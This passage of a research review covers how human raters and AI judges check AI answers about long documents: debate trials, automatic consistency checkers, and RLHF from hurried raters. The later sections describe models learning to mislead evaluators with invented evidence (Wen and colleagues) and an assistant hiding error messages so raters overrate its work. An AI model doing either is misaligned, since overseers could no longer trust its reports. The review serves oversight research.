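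Explanations of long documents are rarely so easy to check. Si and colleagues' ten paragraphs came to about 1,880 words, or eight minutes of reading, so people who spent 2.5 minutes on them were already skimming. A reader can quickly check an explanation that gives the page and exact words of a contradiction, but needs much longer to check one that says a 300-page report never mentions a subject.

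### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI's work to show human raters. They built a model that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and labels a sentence accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence, used the most common label, and took the share of runs that gave this label as the model's confidence.

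The model judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and was right 87.7% of the time. Individual crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority votes 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with the model's 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the model's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

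The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people judge the uncertain sentences. Showing raters the model's label, reasoning and confidence led them to rely on the model too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. If people judged the same 280 sentences, that figure implies they got about 85% of them right. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because raters got better with practice and the assisted trials came later.

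As raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. Krishna and colleagues' highlights also saved time mainly on the first few claims. A developer with a permanent team of raters would therefore have to keep testing whether a tool still helps.

The sentences were claims about the world that raters could look up online, so the trial measured truth instead of faithfulness to a fixed source. The labels treated as correct also came from people, so the researchers would have counted the model as wrong if it found an error those people had missed.

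### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Several groups have since tested the idea with questions about the science fiction stories in *QuALITY*. The judge has little or no access to the story and chooses between two answers, one of them correct.

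The first results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read stories of about 5,000 words. Each writer argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters and could include up to three quotations from the story. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to answer each question. Some saw only the story, others also saw the quotations, and the rest saw the story, quotations and arguments.

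Judges were least accurate with the story alone (63% to 70%), more accurate when they also had quotations and arguments (68% to 72%), and most accurate with the story and quotations but no arguments (72% to 74%). Accuracy within each range depended on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. An argument's appearance also influenced judges somewhat. Ten extra words raised the chance that they chose its answer by 1.2 percentage points, and an extra quotation raised it by 4.2.

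The writers hadn't responded to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could decline to answer, which they did on about 7% of questions. They chose correctly 72.2% of the time with both rounds of argument and 74.8% with only the story and quotations, but the difference was not significant.

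Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the whole story from the judges. Most of the debaters were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that software had confirmed as genuine. The judge asked questions and chose when to stop. In human debates, judges were 84% accurate after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story.

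For comparison, some judges worked with a single consultant, who argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Judges were right 74% of the time with human consultants. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a consultant, so debate gave no advantage.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. Their GPT-4-Turbo debaters drafted each argument 16 times, and another model picked the most persuasive draft. Debates lasted three rounds and at most 900 words, and software again marked genuine quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a consultant and 60% with only the question and answers.

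| Trial | Judges' access to the story | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | 72–74% (quotations) | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Up to 5 minutes | 75% (quotations) | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | 74% (consultant) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | None | 80% (consultant) | 78% |
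| Khan and colleagues | None | 78% (consultant) | 88% |

### Why the debate results differ

Much of the conflict between these results comes from the trials' different baselines. Parrish and colleagues' judges already had genuine quotations and some time with the story, so arguments could add little. In the later trials, judges without a debate had either no help or a consultant who tried to mislead them half the time.

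Quotations seem to matter more than arguments in both kinds of trial. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with quotations and arguments, and lowest with arguments alone. A debater with the wrong answer can invent a plausible story, but the software's check would catch an invented quotation. Competition may still help because it gives each side a reason to find passages the other would leave out. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, a dishonest consultant kept key evidence from the judge.

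Debater quality helps explain why GPT-4 did poorly in 2023. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Even with skilled human debaters, the honest side had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

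The number of debate rounds explains less. A second round didn't help Parrish and colleagues' judges, and Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds. Judges can still make mistakes by stopping early, since 25% of the mistaken judgments in human debates came after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

Accuracy also says little about whether judges know when they might be wrong. Michael and colleagues scored each judge with

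$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they extended the session. A judge who declares 50% at the outset scores −1. One who is 95% sure loses only 0.07 points when right but 4.3 when wrong. The average was −0.89 for human debates, −1.24 for human consultants, and −1.20 and −1.16 for debates and consultancies with GPT-4. Except in human debates, then, the average judge would have scored better by admitting ignorance at the start.

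### From one question to a whole summary

These judges knew that exactly one of two answers was correct. A rater may have to compare two summaries that both contain errors and make many claims. If a summary makes 20 claims and each needs a 900-word debate, the judge must read 18,000 words, which takes about 76 minutes. Each story in Khan and colleagues' study was about 7,000 tokens long, which takes only about 22 minutes to read. Debate saves time only if the source is much longer or the debaters disagree about only a few claims.

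Debate could be especially useful for identifying claims that have no support, because a debater trying to win has a strong incentive to look for a supporting passage. If a capable debater can't produce one, the claim is probably unfaithful. None of the *QuALITY* trials tested this directly.

### Newer debates with human judges

More recent trials use current models but no hidden source, so they test whether debate corrects people's beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among judges who accepted the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a session with a consultant.

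In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their subject. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three rounds of up to 100 words per side. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant.

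The improvement is probably real but modest. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 68% for their accuracy after the debate, so they may have done no better than guessing. The final gap between debate and consultant is also small enough to be due to chance. Combining several judges' votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

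Consultants in both trials had to defend an assigned answer, even a false one. People normally consult a model that gives the answer it rates most likely, and such a model is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies that compared extra assistance with this more realistic baseline, and neither found an overall advantage. According to the paper, no known trial has shown people doing better with debate, or any similar method, than by simply consulting a leading model.

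### AI judges with the whole source

If a model is usually right, a developer may prefer to use it as the judge. Khan and colleagues' results support this for sources of moderate length. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of questions correctly when given the full story, which was better than people did when judging debates. AI judges with access to neither the story nor a debater scored 48%, so they evidently hadn't memorized the stories in training.

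AI judges need the source as much as people do. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares the same AI judges with and without it. Without the source, they flagged 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong. With it, they flagged 25% to 57%, which would still leave people with many false alarms to check. More capable judges were barely more accurate without the source. In a larger test, people had marked 562 errors in 400 answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 173 of these only with the source and 25 only without it, so having the source raised the share of errors it found by 26 percentage points.

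Older automatic checkers can't take in a long source at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six of them on stories, court judgments and sets of research papers, with average lengths of 5,200 to 16,341 tokens. The method has four steps:

1. Software finds the source sentences most similar in meaning to a summary sentence.
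2. It adds the sentences around each match to make a short excerpt.
3. The checker scores the summary sentence against every excerpt, and the software keeps the highest score.
4. The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

Keeping the highest score works when one excerpt is enough to check the sentence. If a sentence combines facts from three chapters, no single excerpt fully supports it, so it can score low even when it is faithful. Mujahid and colleagues found that scores were less reliable for sentences that resembled many parts of the source.

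They also had GPT-4o reword summaries without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "possible" with "not impossible". Scores should have stayed the same, but all six checkers' scores shifted to some degree. Some of the shifts may be justified, since GPT-4o could have introduced errors. But when the researchers left the summaries unchanged and added two sentences on each side of every match, the average score that one checker, AlignScore, gave to the legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64. If a developer accepted only summaries above 0.5, changing that one setting could reverse many verdicts.

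*A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) compared factual consistency checkers on four collections of long documents. The more advanced checkers caught more of the errors in older models' summaries, but they also raised false alarms and had trouble with finer errors.

Large models have biases of their own. Khan and colleagues' AI judges favored longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. AI judges also may not benefit from debate as people do. In Carro and colleagues' trial, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

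### Testing an AI judge against people who did not read

Testing AI judges by their agreement with human raters can favor the worse judge if the raters didn't read the source. Suppose an answer set contains 100 claims, 20 of them false. Hurried raters catch 5 of the false claims and accept everything else. A careful AI judge catches 18, including the raters' 5, and wrongly rejects 2 true claims. It agrees with the raters on 85 claims, while a useless judge that accepts every claim agrees with them on 95.

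| | Correct verdicts | Agreement with the hurried raters |
|---|---|---|
| Careful AI judge | 96% | 85% |
| AI judge that accepts everything | 80% | 95% |

A developer who chose the judge that agreed more often with the raters would pick the useless one, because the careful judge's agreement would fall with every error it caught that the raters missed.

Planted errors avoid the problem because the researchers know the right answer in advance, though such errors may be easier to find than models' natural ones. Another option is to use Cormack and Grossman's method and send only the disagreements to a second reviewer, who would need time to read the source. In this example, the reviewer would check only 15 claims and find that the AI judge was right about 13 of them. The reviewer would still miss the 2 false claims that both the raters and the AI judge accepted, so the developer would also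 need to check a random sample of the claims on which they agreed.

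## Training experiments on what models learn from such ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training models on raters' choices, could pass a blind spot shared by raters on to the next model. Experiments have shown this fairly clearly for answer length. The evidence on faithfulness to long sources is much weaker, because the best-known experiment had serious flaws and nobody has run a direct test.

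### From a blind spot to a trained model

A reward model trained on hurried raters' labels can give high scores to whatever swayed those raters. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Its answers improve in ways the raters noticed, but they can stay the same or get worse in other ways.

Training against the reward model can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Developers usually penalize a model for moving away from its starting behavior, and the strength of the penalty, β, limits how far it moves. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for where such training ends up:

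$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

Here *π₀(y)* is the probability that the starting model writes answer *y*, *π(y)* is the probability after training, and *r(y)* is the reward. In the earlier illustration, hurried raters chose the flawed answer 52% of the time, which put it 0.10 points ahead. If the starting model writes the flawed and faithful answers equally often and β is 0.04, a value researchers have used for language models, the trained model writes the flawed one 92% of the time.

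That result is fragile because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, a reward model learns the average of preferences formed under different conditions. If just 6% of the labels came from raters who had read the whole story, the faithful answer would be slightly ahead. If a fifth did, the same training would produce the faithful answer almost every time. Both calculations assume that training reaches its theoretical end point and that the reward model can tell which answer is faithful, which it can't do reliably without the source.

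*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general theory of raters who see only part of what a model did. In the theory, a rater estimates the value of the work from what they saw and what they believe about the rest, and training maximizes that estimate instead of the real value. In one example, an AI assistant installing software can hide its error messages. A rater who sees no errors may assume the installation worked, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

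Lang and colleagues proved that when training of this kind leads to worse behavior than the best available, the model is doing at least one of two things. It may be making raters overestimate its work, which they call deceptive inflation. In a grounded answer, this might mean inventing a claim about a chapter nobody checks. It may also be sacrificing real value to make a good impression, which they call overjustification and which might mean adding many unnecessary citations. The proof assumes that what the model did fully determines what raters see.

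### Growth in answer length

Length is easy to measure, so researchers have studied it more than faithfulness. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three collections of preferences. Training on WebGPT, a collection of human choices between long answers to open questions, lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

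They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. AI judges standing in for human raters preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from ordinary training. The judges may have had their own length bias, but the answers from the model trained on length alone averaged only 118 tokens, so training must have changed more than their length.

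The WebGPT reward model predicted raters' choices 61.5% of the time, and its scores correlated with answer length at 0.72. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation fell to −0.13 and accuracy to 52.6%, close to guessing. A different change to the training cut the correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy, so the labels contained some information besides length.

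Newer models also learn to write longer answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training doubled the average length of answers from Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 on a chat test. A method that adjusts rewards for length kept the average at 1,178 and raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8.

A cruder correction for length can make a model more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted points for every token while training a small Llama model. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty neither raised confidence nor lowered accuracy. One likely reason is that hedging takes extra words, and reward models tend to score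 confident answers higher. Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters missed more errors in confident answers, so correcting for length this way could make errors harder for raters to catch.

### Training a model to answer questions about stories

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on misleading answers about long texts. They described it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used *QuALITY* questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens, which take about 16 minutes to read, and kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one as choices. A model based on Llama 2 had to pick an answer and argue for it.

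The researchers trained the model with two reward models. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 human judgments of arguments about these stories, which Khan and colleagues had collected for their debate trials. The general one learned from 38,716 Chatbot Arena preferences. Neither set of labels came from raters working under a time limit on long documents. Khan and colleagues' judges had no time limit, though they couldn't read the full story and relied partly on quotations that software had checked.

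The time limit applied only to the final evaluation. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per item to consult the passage and judge the model's answer. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and didn't know whether the answer came from the model before or after training. The researchers had dropped ten recruits after a practice round, especially those who blindly agreed with the arguments.

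| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong answers judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Wrong answers approved, as a share of all answers (derived) | +10.8 points | +8.4 points |
| Right answers approved, as a share of all answers (derived) | −4.8 points | +1.0 point |

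The model's correctness barely changed. The last two rows assume it didn't change at all, and separate wrong answers from right ones much as the figures derived from Irons and colleagues' trial do. Here, the change in approval plus the change in the evaluators' error rate equals twice the change in accepted wrong answers. By this calculation, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators even accepted fewer right answers than before.

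Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, so the trained model's success doesn't seem to come from evaluators trying less. Its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers. It gave correct answers more often, and it misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. They concluded that the flawed rewards had taught the other models to exploit human weaknesses. They described their training method as standard practice.

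### The critique and the reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that the models they trained with the original code chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then found two major problems in the code.

First, neither reward model saw the story during training. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so it could reward plausibility but could not check the evidence. A table in Wen and colleagues' appendix omits the story from the reward models' inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the trained model, which did see part of the story, so readers could hardly have recognized the problem.

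Second, the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set no longer contained enough to determine the answer. A model that can't find the answer can do little to increase its reward through accuracy, and can earn more by arguing well for a guess.

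The critics reran only the version with the general reward model. With the original setup, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. They used no human evaluators in any run.

| Version | Full story available | Result |
|---|---|---|
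| Original setup | No | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly |
| New model and instructions | No | Accuracy stayed near chance |
| New model and instructions | Yes | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

The last row shows that training can make a model more accurate when the story is available, but not that the missing text caused the original result. In the middle row, the story was still missing, yet accuracy no longer fell as reward rose. The new model or the new instructions must have caused this, and Chandna and colleagues couldn't afford the runs needed to find out which. In their summary, they nevertheless attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text.

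The middle row also supports the critics less than it seems to. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, and a model whose accuracy stays near chance could still become more persuasive. Testing that would have required human evaluators. The perfect-reward experiment raises another doubt about the critics' case, because if it used the same shortened stories, its gain in correctness means the model could learn something about which answers were right, perhaps from their wording.

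In a reply published with the critics' post, the original authors said the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They also said that training software commonly shortens long inputs, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. In their view, whether an experiment elicits misbehavior intentionally is a matter of degree.

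The reply is partly convincing. A reward model without the story is a fair imitation of a rater who never opens the source, the extreme case of the problem this kind of training might cause. But most hurried raters read some of the source, and Khan and colleagues' judges had verified quotations. Cutting the story for the model being trained is harder to defend, because nothing in how people rate answers corresponds to it. The original paper also presented the setup as standard and didn't mention these choices, which changes what readers can conclude from it.

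The critique does not undermine the human measurements. People with three minutes and access to the passage accepted 41% to 47% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65% to 70% afterward. These figures show how easily wrong answers can pass a short check when the arguments for them are good, however the model learned to write them. But the story experiment now gives little support to the claim that ordinary preference training produces such arguments. Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk plausible, and say that training on user feedback has caused the problem in real products.

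Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with computer programs. Evaluators accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before the model was trained and 47.9% afterward. The critics found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They didn't rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

### Reward models that can see the source

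Giving the reward model the source solves only part of the problem, because the model may not use it well. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers about texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Some models were nearly perfect on texts under 1,000 tokens, but all fell below 50% accuracy by 4,000 tokens, a length a person can read in about 13 minutes.

Tang and colleagues describe this as nearly random judgment, but some scores were far below the 50% that guessing would give, including one model's 0% on long reasoning tasks at the maximum length. Many of these failures were probably invalid outputs, since they found that models often ignored the required format on long inputs. The correct choices came from automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference summary, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict careful human raters' choices.

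To train better reward models, the researchers had a strong model judge answers using only the relevant parts of a document, then restored the rest of the document. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 31.3% to 43.9%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9%. Guessing would score 37.5% on the same mix of tasks, so even the improved model was an unreliable judge.

A reward that checks claims against the source can create new shortcuts. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the share of its sentences that five retrieved passages supported. As with claim-level rating, an answer could score well by saying very little. The reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of text copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and a measure of correct answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

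When Pham and colleagues penalized copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of questions. They had more success when they rewarded only supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added something to the question. Across several models and collections, this typically reduced errors in the model's own sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones. The passages were short, so a similar reward might work less well on a book.

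*GRACE* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final answer made a small model more accurate but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both accuracy and faithfulness. For long documents, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward based on an AI judge that checks every claim, but says that such judges become less reliable as the text gets longer. The developers therefore also inserted facts from a database into long documents, among distracting material, so that software could check answers against those facts without a judge.

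### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments compares models trained on labels from raters who read the source with models trained on labels from those who didn't. Earlier work on label quality mostly varied the rate of random mistakes. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reversed up to 35% of labels at random, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated labels with error rates from 5% to 38%. Random mistakes weaken the reward for faithfulness, but they don't consistently reward another trait the way raters' shared preference for confident answers does.

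A direct test could work as follows:

1. Researchers collect pairs of answers about documents of known length, and plant errors in some of them.
2. They randomly assign raters to read the whole source or to have three minutes with it. Software records what each rater opens.
3. They train one reward model on each group's labels, and give both reward models the full source.
4. They train copies of the same starting model with each reward model, repeating the training several times.
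5. New raters who have read the sources check the finished models' answers for errors and omissions, without knowing which model wrote them.

The test would also need a third set of labels, made by randomly reversing some of the full readers' choices until they contained as many errors as the hurried raters' labels. If the model trained on hurried labels did worse than the model trained on this third set, the harm would come from what hurried raters favor and not just from how often they are wrong. Researchers should also measure the length and confidence of the finished models' answers, as Lamparth and colleagues advise, because a bias may not show in the reward model's test scores.

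*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) provides a partial precedent. Researchers taught groups of people to judge by different rules, learned a reward function from each group's preferences, and compared the resulting behavior. Teaching one rule led to near-optimal behavior more often than teaching the other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends letting raters answer "cannot judge". Adding a group of hurried raters who have that option could show whether it prevents some of the damage.

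For stories of about 5,000 words, developers could afford labels from people who have read the source, provided that each reader judges many answers about it. Suppose each group provides 8,525 labels, as many as Wen and colleagues' task-specific reward model had, and the stories are 5,194 words long. If a rater reads a story once in 22 minutes and then spends three minutes on each of 20 pairs of answers about it, the group that reads in full would need about 580 hours in total, or $8,700 at $15 an hour. The hurried group would need about 850 hours, because its raters would need a new story for every pair so that they don't become familiar with one.
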